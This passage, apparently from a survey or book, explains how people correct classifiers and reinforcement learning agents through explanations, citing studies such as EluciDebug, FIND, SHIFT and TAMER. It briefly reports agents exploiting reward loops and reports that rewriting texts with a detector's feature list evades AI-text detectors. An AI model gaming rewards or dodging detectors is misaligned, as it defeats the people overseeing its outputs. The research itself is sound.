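Alice might start by making "budget" more important to the project. To raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.50, the program increases the smoothing term from 1 to 9, since (9 + 5)/(19 + 9) = 0.50. But the larger denominator applies to every word in the project folder, so Bob's name becomes even less probable there, falling from 1/20 to 1/28. The message stays in hockey, and no position of the "budget" bar would move it, though 0.50 comes closest to doing so.

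| Alice's edit | Bob's name favours hockey by | "budget" favours project by | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 | Hockey, 60% |
| Raise "budget" in project to 0.50 | 12.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 | Hockey, 56% |
| Raise Bob's name in project to 0.24 | 1.9 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 | Project, 72% |
| Delete Bob's name from the word list | no effect | 3.5 to 1 | Project, 78% |

The side effect is large here because four words share all the probability. In a classifier with thousands of words, raising one would barely affect the others.

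A fixed number of invented occurrences would also have less effect as Alice filed more mail. EluciDebug therefore rescales the smoothing term to keep its ratio to the real count constant. If "budget" later occurs ten times in the project folder instead of five, its smoothing term rises from 9 to 18. This rule doesn't cover words with no real occurrences in a folder, such as Bob's name in the project folder, because the ratio is undefined.

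### Where people get stuck

EluciDebug's design responds to problems that people had with earlier prototypes. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested an email program that answered nine kinds of question, such as why a message would not go to a particular folder. Users corrected some of the answers by dragging bars between "Required" and "Forbidden". The 22 participants, all students without a computer science background, worked in pairs so that they would think aloud. Each pair had 40 minutes to file messages from Enron mailboxes into five folders in a way that would improve later predictions.

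The pairs filed 16 messages on average and got stuck 29 times. In 40% of these cases they could not decide which word or message to work on. The classifier used about 6,000 words, and one pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and found a reason to reject each. Another 28% of the difficulties were about how a change would affect other predictions. Only 12% were about how to use the bars, such as which way to drag them. So people mostly understood the tool but did not know where to apply it.

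Some of the confusion about side effects came from what Kulesza and colleagues call the popularity effect, in which the folder with the most filed messages dominated the predictions. A few changes could wrongly move dozens of messages into that folder. People who concentrated on one folder at a time had this problem repeatedly.

In 42% of their requests for information, participants wanted concrete advice about which words to change, by how much, and what would happen. A program can calculate which changes would move the current message, but identifying those that will also help with future messages is much harder, and Kulesza and colleagues left this as an open problem. They could not measure accuracy objectively because the participants were sorting other people's mail. They mention a further experiment, on less subjective material, in which people who labelled words produced significantly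 more accurate classifiers than people who labelled whole items.

The 2010 work on labelling transcripts found other problems. It began with nine students who marked up transcripts on paper. Before they saw any explanations, almost all thought the program looked for single keywords. Afterwards, seven mentioned relationships between passages and five mentioned probabilities, although they still expected the program to follow firm rules. In the later test with 74 people, many were confused to read that a word's absence had counted as evidence. EluciDebug avoids this problem because its version of naive Bayes ignores absent words.

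The pie charts that showed the program's certainty could also sway people's labels. One participant told Kulesza and colleagues, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide", and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A label that a person copies from the model adds no new information.

### The design principles

Kulesza and colleagues based EluciDebug on seven principles. Three concern the explanation, which should be sound (containing only what is true of the model), complete (leaving out nothing important) and not overwhelming. EluciDebug's word cloud is sound because the program computes it from the same probabilities as the prediction. For completeness, the program displays the folder sizes, its certainty and the full list of words. When a user types a possible new word, the program shows how many messages contain it.

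The case for soundness and completeness comes partly from a study of music recommendations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people songs chosen by a program that combined 100 decision trees, along with explanations on paper. The people given the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four best scores for understanding the program, although the researchers had expected them to be overloaded. Explanations that replaced the 100 trees with a rule about a single feature took more mental effort and lost people's trust. Only about four people saw each version of the explanations, so this is weak evidence.

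A complete explanation of a model with thousands of words would overwhelm users, so Kulesza and colleagues simplified the model instead of the explanation. EluciDebug starts with the ten words that have the highest information gain, meaning that their presence or absence best predicts which folder a text belongs in. In preliminary tests, increasing the list from ten words to 50 did not improve accuracy.

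The other four principles concern the correction:

- **Actionable.** Users make corrections on the explanation itself. In EluciDebug this applies to the bars but not to the word cloud, which users cannot edit.
- **Reversible.** Feedback can make a classifier worse, so users can undo any number of changes to the word list.
- **Honours feedback.** The model should do what the user asks. An earlier method had blended the user's weight for a word with the model's own, which frustrated people because the program seemed to disobey them.
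- **Shows incremental changes.** After each action, green and red arrows mark what rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.

### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The messages were old posts from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, two topics that share words like "player" and "team". The program started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that gave no explanations and accepted only labels.

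| Average per person | Labels only | Explanations and word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed, adjusted | none | 34.5, 8.2, 18.3 |
| F1 of the classifier they trained | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| F1 when retrained on their labels with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental model score (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

F1 combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The group with explanations and word feedback trained better classifiers with about a quarter as many labels. They also rated their version as more helpful, and Kulesza and colleagues found no evidence that it felt like more work to them.

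A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works. To measure people's mental models, the researchers showed them three training messages about swimming and tennis, then asked where the classifier would file 12 new ones and why. The group that had used the full version scored 52% higher than the other group. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8. But people in the full-version group had a sheet of the classifier's important words during this test, so their scores partly reflect what they could look up.

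Both groups did poorly on questions about the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8, and most people in each group answered none of these questions correctly. Folder size had caused much of the confusion in the 2011 study, and EluciDebug's bar chart of folder sizes did not make its effect clear.

### Why labels won when the classifier used every word

During the experiment, people trained classifiers that could use only a short list of words. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each classifier on the messages its user had labelled, using every word in those messages as a feature and leaving out the word edits. The result reversed, with the group that had only labelled messages scoring 0.94 and the group that had also edited words scoring 0.87.

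The main reason is the amount of data. The labelling group had supplied almost four times as many examples, but a classifier limited to ten words could not use most of the information in them. The short word list kept the explanations manageable but also put the people who only labelled at a disadvantage. The preliminary tests had stopped at 50 words and did not show this effect.

For the other group, training on their 47 labels with all words and no edits gave an F1 of 0.87, slightly better than the 0.85 they had reached with about 60 word edits each. This suggests that much of the benefit of the edits came from making up for the short word list.

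The word-feedback group chose their labels well. After the same number of actions, the labelling group's classifiers were never better, with either set of words. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that word feedback suits situations where labels are scarce or hard to get, such as a new, empty folder, and that a mix of word feedback and labelling may be suitable when labelling is quick. The word tools also seemed to discourage people from labelling. Three people with access to them labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

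### Explanations or word feedback?

The experiment cannot show whether the explanations or the word feedback caused the difference between the groups, because one group received both and the other received neither. People might have done just as well if they could type in important words without seeing the model's reasons. Or the explanations might have helped them choose better messages to label. The study reports a modest correlation of 0.28 between people's mental model scores and their classifiers' F1 scores, but this does not separate the two effects either, because it pools both groups, which differed on both measures.

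In the 2010 test, only one of four displays led to reliably better classifiers, which suggests that what people see affects the quality of their feedback. But every display showed some of the model's reasons, so no group gave word feedback without seeing them. Smith-Renner and colleagues later varied explanations and feedback separately.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) also compares types of feedback, but to study people's trust and their impression of the system's accuracy, which may change even if the classifier does not. The experiment compares no feedback, feedback on the decision and feedback on the explanation, using a program that sorts passages from computer science and history textbooks.

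### Removing words from a newsgroup classifier

In the hockey experiment, word feedback helped people who had few labels. It can also help when labeled examples are plentiful but contain a shortcut. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues tested their classifier for messages about atheism and Christianity, which relied on words like "Posting". It was 94% accurate on held-out messages but only 57.3% accurate on 819 new web pages per topic.

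Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to clean up the classifier. The workers were not machine learning experts and did not know that the web pages existed. Each worker saw ten messages, with the ten words LIME had identified as most important in each, and marked words to delete. The first ten workers' deletions produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned up each of these, and five more cleaned up each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers.

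Accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds. For comparison, a version that the researchers cleaned by hand reached 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the original on the held-out messages, at 88.6%. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn could produce a better classifier in just under 11 minutes.

The researchers also tested how best to choose the ten messages, which bears on the difficulty people had in 2011 with knowing where to look. Their method gives each word *j* an importance

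*Iⱼ* = √( Σᵢ |*Wᵢⱼ*| )

where *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight of word *j* in LIME's explanation of message *i*. It then looks for the ten messages whose explanations together cover the greatest total importance. Each word counts only once, so a second message with the same explanation adds nothing. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds whichever message contributes the most new importance. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total. With messages chosen this way, people removed 200 words on average over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were random, and their classifiers were more accurate.

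People largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the users and 68 by all of them. Most people can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but only Alice knows what Bob writes to her about. A deletion that people agree on may still not help, and Wu, Weld and Heer later examined how edits based on individual examples can go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that removed words without seeing explanations, so their experiment doesn't show whether people could have done as well with a plain list of the classifier's words.

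## How can people correct a neural text classifier?

Users of EluciDebug could correct a word by dragging its bar, because a naive Bayes classifier keeps a separate number for each word in each folder. In a neural classifier, the first part of the network turns a text into a list of values, called hidden features, and the last layer weighs these features to choose a class. The network has no separate number for each word in each class. It learns in training what each feature responds to, and the features have no names. The networks in *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) had 27,030 adjustable numbers in the first part and 62 in the last layer.

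People can still delete a word from the training texts and retrain, as the workers in Ribeiro's experiment did. But a network can also learn phrases whose individual words are harmless. One of the networks in *FIND*, trained on reviews of clothes, learned to treat "my … year old" as a sign of a happy customer, because of reviews like "my 3 year old son loves this". Someone reading explanations one review at a time might never notice the pattern.

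### Switching off hidden features

FIND lets people judge the hidden features themselves. The networks were convolutional, a common design for text classification at the time, with 30 hidden features each. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Trace each feature back to words.** Each feature scores every sequence of two, three or four words in a text (the length is fixed for each feature) and keeps only the highest score. The program records the winning sequence for every training text.
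2. **Draw a word cloud.** The cloud for a feature contains its winning sequences, with higher-scoring ones in larger type.
3. **Ask people what the cloud suggests.** They choose one of the classes or answer that it could be either.
4. **Disable features that fail the test.** If most people do not choose the class that the last layer uses the feature for, the program switches the feature off.
5. **Retrain the last layer.** The first part of the network stays as it is, and the last layer learns new weights for the remaining features from the original training data.

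For other network designs, the first step requires layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a feature's value and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, layer by layer, until each word has a share.

The fourth step uses a mask. If **f** is the list of feature values, **W** the weights of the last layer and **b** a constant for each class, the probabilities of the classes are

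**p** = softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**) **f** + **b**)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. **Q** has the same shape as **W** and starts as all ones. The ⊙ operator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Disabling a feature sets its column in **Q** to zeros.

Suppose Alice's mail program is such a network, and only two features respond to Bob's message about the project. One responds to phrases like "Bob here", has the value 2 and adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the hockey score. The other responds to phrases like "budget report", has the value 1 and adds 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 to the project score. The program chooses hockey with 69% certainty. If Alice disables the first feature, the hockey score falls to 0 and the program chooses the project with 77% certainty, even before retraining. But if the first feature also responded to "game tonight", disabling it would remove that evidence too.

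### What crowd workers could and could not fix

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people can tell good features from bad ones. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each feature's word cloud, and the researchers sorted each network's features into a top, middle and bottom ten. For the restaurant reviews, the F1 score averaged over both classes was 0.732 with all features, 0.743 with the bottom ten disabled, 0.710 with the middle ten disabled and 0.676 with the top ten disabled.

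The order matches the workers' ratings, so the workers learned something real about the features from the word clouds. The gain from disabling the bottom ten is much smaller than the variation between training runs, and on the product reviews the same step lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821. The method also worked less well on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Disabling that network's middle ten features did more damage than disabling its top ten. The researchers suspect their word clouds did not accurately show what those features respond to.

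The next experiment, on gender bias, used one set of networks to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies and another to recognise abusive messages. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on these data misjudge female surgeons and male nurses, and often label harmless texts about women as abusive. Workers were told not to treat gender words as evidence for a class. Afterwards one annotator reviewed the word clouds again and disabled every feature with prominent gender words, even if it also responded to other words.

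| Task | Who judged the features | Features disabled (of 30) | F1 | Gender gap in false positives | Gender gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| | One annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| | Crowd workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
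| | One annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

All figures are averages over three networks. Each gap is the absolute difference between the error rate for texts with male words and the overall error rate, plus the same difference for texts with female words. A gap of 0 would mean that the error rates are equal.

The workers' answers removed a good part of the bias in classifying surgeons and nurses, with little loss in performance, but they increased the bias in detecting abusive messages. The annotator's stricter rule reduced the bias in the abusive-message task, but only by about as much as it varied between training runs, and F1 fell by four points.

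The workers left many biased features in place because these features also detected something relevant. One feature responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", and most workers reasonably answered that this suggests a surgeon. They could only keep or drop the whole feature, so they couldn't remove the bias without also losing the relevant information.

The last experiment tested whether disabling features helps a network with unfamiliar texts, using the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity that Ribeiro's workers had cleaned up. Many of the word clouds for atheism consisted of people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two topics. In the network trained on clothing reviews, most features were already sound, and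 the workers' votes disabled six. F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.701 on reviews of music and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products.

In both debugging experiments, the researchers compared the corrected networks only with the originals. They did not disable the same number of features at random, for example, which would have shown how much the workers' judgement contributed.

### When a model has too many features to read

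A person can look through word clouds for 30 features, but BERT, a language model that many classifiers were built on at the time, has 768 features before its last layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and another, that one feature may detect several patterns.

People can look for faults to correct by grouping texts according to the words that most influenced the classifier. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, did this with a BERT classifier that recognised negative film reviews with 93% accuracy. They computed word attributions for 2,500 reviews that it had called negative and sorted the reviews into five groups with similar top words. In one group, the most important words were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Almost all the reviews in this group contained ratings like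 "4 / 10", so the classifier could predict the label without using the rest of the text. The group included only half of the sampled reviews with ratings. At least 12% of reviews in the collection contain such a rating. Ebert and colleagues describe finding such patterns as a first step towards improving a model, but they did not go on to correct the classifier.

A sparse autoencoder deals with the other problem, features that mix several patterns. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A component of the model produces a list of numbers **x** for each piece of text. The autoencoder rewrites that list as

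**x** = Σᵢ *fᵢ*(**x**) **v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**(**x**)

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, *fᵢ*(**x**) is how active that feature is, **b** is a constant and **ε**(**x**) is the part of **x** that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as **x** has numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ Σᵢ |*fᵢ*(**x**)|, where λ sets how strongly activity is penalised, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few active features. This makes each feature more likely to represent one thing, such as female names. The error term contained 1% to 15% of the variation in **x**, and a person can't inspect that part.

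### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a correction method they call SHIFT. They tested it on a case in which labels cannot help. Their training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a single layer trained on top of Pythia-70M. They corrected it as follows:

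1. Find the features that matter to the classifier. The importance of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when the feature's activity is set to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so the program estimates it from gradients. In this case, 67 features passed the threshold.
2. Inspect each of the 67. The person sees the passages that activate the feature most and the words whose probability changes most without it.
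3. Set every feature that has nothing to do with the task to zero.
4. Optionally, train the last layer again on the same biased data.

They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including one that responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
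|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Limited to similarity with 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
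| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would agree with gender 50% of the time. After the removal and retraining, the classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data, which Marks and colleagues assumed a developer would not have. Retraining did not bring back the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted every label, presumably because little information about gender was left for the last layer to use. Selecting features by hand worked as well overall as selecting them with gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group (the groups are the four combinations of gender and profession).

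The autoencoder mattered because its features were easier to interpret than neurons, the model's own units. Marks and colleagues also wanted to select neurons by hand but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate survey, raters gave the features that mattered most in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the corresponding neurons 36.0.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Marks and colleagues built the biased data and also chose which features to remove. They present SHIFT as a method for removing cues that nobody has identified in advance, but they knew that the cue was gender. The outside raters were machine learning researchers, and they only scored how interpretable the features were. Gender is also easy to recognise, since many of the 67 features responded to pronouns or first names. An expert checking a medical classifier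 may find it much harder to tell which features are irrelevant.

### Later work on sparse features

Researchers have since automated parts of this method. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced the search for important features with a regression. Their program records the features' activity once, then fits a linear model that predicts the label from only a few of them, which gives a person a list to inspect. In a test of generalising beyond the training data, their method was about as accurate as earlier ones and needed much less computation. They tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

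*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of the gender experiment without a human judge. A second classifier learns to predict gender from the model's activity, and the test removes the features that this classifier relies on most. Human raters confirmed that the selected features matched the intended concept. Researchers compare autoencoders by how much of the bias disappears.

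The score has turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked it while training several autoencoders. When the program removed 500 features, the score fell as training went on. Taken at face value, this would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With ten features removed, the score still fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial data, where the true features are known, worse autoencoders scored higher when many features were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score.

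This makes a good score on the automated test weak evidence that an autoencoder will help a person correct a model. It does not refute the 2024 result, since Marks and colleagues measured the accuracy of the corrected classifier directly. But the evidence for the human part of the method is still mainly their judgements on one small model.

Better tools may make those judgements easier. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for analysing text classifiers. It shows passages that activate a feature, the errors the classifier makes on them, and how the prediction changes with the feature's activity. Users can also type in their own text to see whether it activates the feature, which lets them check a guess about what the feature means before they act on it.

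### Marking the reasons in the training data

People can also give a neural classifier reasons without inspecting it. When annotators label a text, they can mark the phrases that justify the label. These marks are called annotator rationales, and training then pushes the model to rely on the marked phrases.

One way to correct a text classifier is to train its attention weights, which are the shares, adding up to 1, that a network gives to the parts of an input when it combines them. For example, a network might give "Bob" a share of 0.7 in a message to Alice, and "budget", "report" and "late" 0.1 each. Alice has marked "budget" and "report" as her reasons for filing the message under the project. Training could add a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the marked words' total share, which is about 1.6 for a share of 0.2 and about 0.1 for a share of 0.9. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021),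 in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a system by Cho and colleagues that answers questions about tables. People mark the relevant parts of the table and the question, and the system's attention weights are trained on those marks.

Rationales are most useful when labels are scarce. The *FIND* paper cites several studies from 2007 to 2019 in which rationales or similar prior knowledge helped models that had few training examples. With plenty of varied examples, a model can learn which words matter from the labels alone.

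If the training data contain a shortcut, training may also need to discourage the network from using unmarked words. Otherwise, if an annotator marks "surgical expertise" in a surgeon's biography, the network can use that phrase and still rely on "his". Friedrich and colleagues' image classifier similarly kept relying on the planted square when they rewarded it only for using the right region.

Treating every unmarked word as irrelevant is risky, however, because people leave some relevant words unmarked. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that Ghai and colleagues found people tend to concentrate their feedback on the few features that differ most from what they expected. Lay people were also poor at correcting the size of a feature's weight. An annotator may therefore leave a word unmarked only because they had already marked enough.

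Marking words may also be too simple for tasks that depend on how words combine. For hate speech detection, Yao and colleagues had people write rules instead. For example, a rule might make the model give more weight to "dumb", to a hateful word directly after it, and to their combination. These rules give the model more information than highlights do, but writing them takes more skill. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wrote their survey in 2021, nobody had compared the ways of using feedback to find out which suits which task or model.

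### How often real people have corrected neural models

The survey covers 15 studies in which researchers used feedback on explanations of language models to improve the models. Real people gave the feedback in ten studies and simulated users in four. The source of the feedback in the remaining study is unreported. Most of the experiments with people used simple models such as naive Bayes.

Only four of the ten studies with people corrected a neural model, and of those four, only *FIND* recruited participants on a crowdsourcing site. Participants in two of the others had experience with machine learning or language processing. All 15 studies used English data, and most were about text classification. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report the criticism that the planted or known faults were often too easy, since a developer could have removed many of them by deleting punctuation or names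 before training.

### Detectors of AI-written text that show their reasons

People have good reason to want to correct classifiers that detect AI-written text, because a wrong verdict can harm a student or a job applicant. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that give readable reasons for their verdicts. They trained sparse autoencoders at four depths of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, and had another language model write a short description of each feature. They tested each description by having that second model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 other texts. They then trained a simple linear classifier on only the features whose descriptions passed. For each text, the program can list the features that contributed most to the verdict.

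| Detector | F1 on text like the training data | F1 on a test set from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained as a detector | 98.0% | 75.2% |
| Readable features of that network | 96.8% | 75.4% |
| Readable features of the original language model | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Hand-designed features such as punctuation and parts of speech | 77.9% | 72.0% |

The readable version of the trained detector lost very little accuracy. Features from the original language model, before it was trained as a detector, did much better on unfamiliar text.

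To test whether the reasons were accurate, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one listed feature at a time. Removing a feature tended to change the detector's verdict more when the detector had rated that feature as more important. This correlation was strong for peer reviews of scientific papers (0.69 to 0.81) and weaker for general text (0.36 to 0.62). Simply asking for an AI-written text to sound more human changed the verdict for at most 8.7% of texts. When the rewriting model received the list of features and repeated the process three times, it changed 60% to 100% of verdicts. This is good evidence that the lists contain most of what the detectors use, but writers can also use the lists to avoid detection.

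The reasons also exposed possible shortcuts. On the peer reviews, every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained was almost perfect, which made them suspect that the task was too easy. One influential feature responded to double colons after bold section headings, a pattern found in 11 reviews by people and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose, as with the rule about one colleague's messages in the 2007 email study. The double colons identify these GPT-4o reviews, but a different model, or GPT-4o with different instructions, might not use them.

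Dugan and colleagues want providers to decide case by case which features a detector may use. In their main experiments, they tested the detectors and the feature descriptions, but no auditor removed a feature to see whether the detector improved. Removing a feature from a linear classifier is easy. Knowing what the feature responds to may be harder, because the descriptions tend to be too broad. A feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" could be described as "the name Tom", and an informal check found this kind of error in about half of the features examined. An auditor who relies on the description may therefore remove something narrower than intended and leave part of the shortcut in place.

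## How can a person explain feedback to a reinforcement learning agent?

People can correct a text classifier by pointing at words, because each text is a single case with a single right answer. A reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of choices, and a trainer who watches it drive a simulated car usually gives only evaluative feedback ("good" or "bad"). Researchers have tried to let the trainer add a reason, such as by pointing to the stop sign that made braking the right choice. In almost all of this work, only the person gives explanations, so the trainer sees what the agent does but not what it bases its choices on.

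### Learning from "good" and "bad"

A trainer's evaluative feedback can serve as rewards for an ordinary learning algorithm, with "good" counted as 1 and "bad" as −1. Such an algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so if the trainer praises every step towards a goal, the agent may learn to step back and forth to collect more praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found such reward loops.

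TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, does not add up feedback over time. It assumes that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences of an action before judging it. The agent learns a function *H*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action *a* in state *s*, and it always takes the action with the highest prediction. In a later version, Deep TAMER, a neural network represents *H*. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, write its loss for one judgement *f*, which is 1 or −1, as

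L = Σ ( *H*(*s*, *a*) − *f* )²

The sum covers the agent's most recent states and actions because people react late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes another 6 to 24 decisions. In simulations by Arakawa and colleagues, feedback could harm an agent that ignored the delay.

### Praise depends on what came before

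TAMER assumes that an action in a given state always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock and treats.

The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers rated the same first step.

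| Dog's behaviour in rounds 1 and 2 | Mean rating of the first step in round 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step after bad behaviour and punished it after better behaviour. Ratings in the "bad" group differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action relative to the agent's current policy π. They model this with the advantage function:

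*A*^π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) − *V*^π(*s*)

*Q*^π is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. *V*^π is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted path 3. If a dog always walks through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, so the dog should be praised for taking it. If a dog always takes the shortest permitted path, the detour's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1.

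For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, but the workers punished that dog too. They may have lost patience with a dog that had not improved in two rounds of training. So the experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage function.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly:

Δ*θ* = α · *f* · ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) / *π*(*s*, *a*)

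Here *θ* stands for the numbers that determine the policy, *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more probable and punishment makes it less probable. Dividing by the probability compensates for the trainer seeing probable actions more often. If the trainer says nothing, the policy doesn't change, so the trainer can stop praising an action once the agent has learned it.

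In TAMER, a smaller reward can undo what an agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying until driving forward had the higher prediction.

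COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, did all the training and used strategies that suit it.

Later studies used many more trainers, though the trainers still gave no reasons for their feedback. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms. The trainers moved a mouse over a scale while the agent played, and the system added their ratings to the game's own rewards. Ten minutes of feedback raised the agents' success rate by up to 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

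Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed these recordings and found that trainers often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. They attribute this to rising expectations, since a trainer may praise exploration at first and later want the agent to head for the goal. Inattentive scoring would produce the same inconsistency, so the cause is uncertain. Ji and Chen's method works in either case if scores are fairly consistent over a few seconds. It compares only scores from the same five-second window, which gives 45 pairs from ten scores, and treats small differences as ties. The pairs then train a reward model, which scores behaviour so that the agent can keep learning after the person has left. Combining the reward models of all the trainers gave good results even though some individual trainers were unreliable.

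### Marking the objects that mattered

EXPAND, which Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, adds a visual reason to each judgement. It works as follows:

1. After every few rounds of play, the system shows the trainer a replay.
2. The trainer judges actions as good or bad and marks the objects that mattered with boxes.
3. The system makes five copies of each marked image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
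4. The agent trains on the game's own rewards and on the feedback, using both the original images and the copies.

To save the trainer effort, software detects and tracks the objects. In the car racing game Enduro, it highlights every lane and car, and the trainer deselects only the irrelevant ones.

The blurred copies serve much the same purpose as the counterexamples in CAIPI, but the trainer marks what is relevant rather than what should be ignored, so anything they forget to mark is treated as irrelevant.

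The agent estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action and takes the action with the highest value. The advantage loss compares these values with the trainer's judgement. If the trainer calls action *a* good, the loss is the gap between the agent's favourite action and *a*:

L_A = max *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *a*′ ranges over all actions. This is zero if *a* is already the favourite. If the trainer calls *a* bad and it is the agent's favourite, the loss is

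L_A = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − ( max *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − 0.05 )

where *a*′ now ranges over all actions except *a*. If *a* is bad and the agent already prefers another action, the loss is zero.

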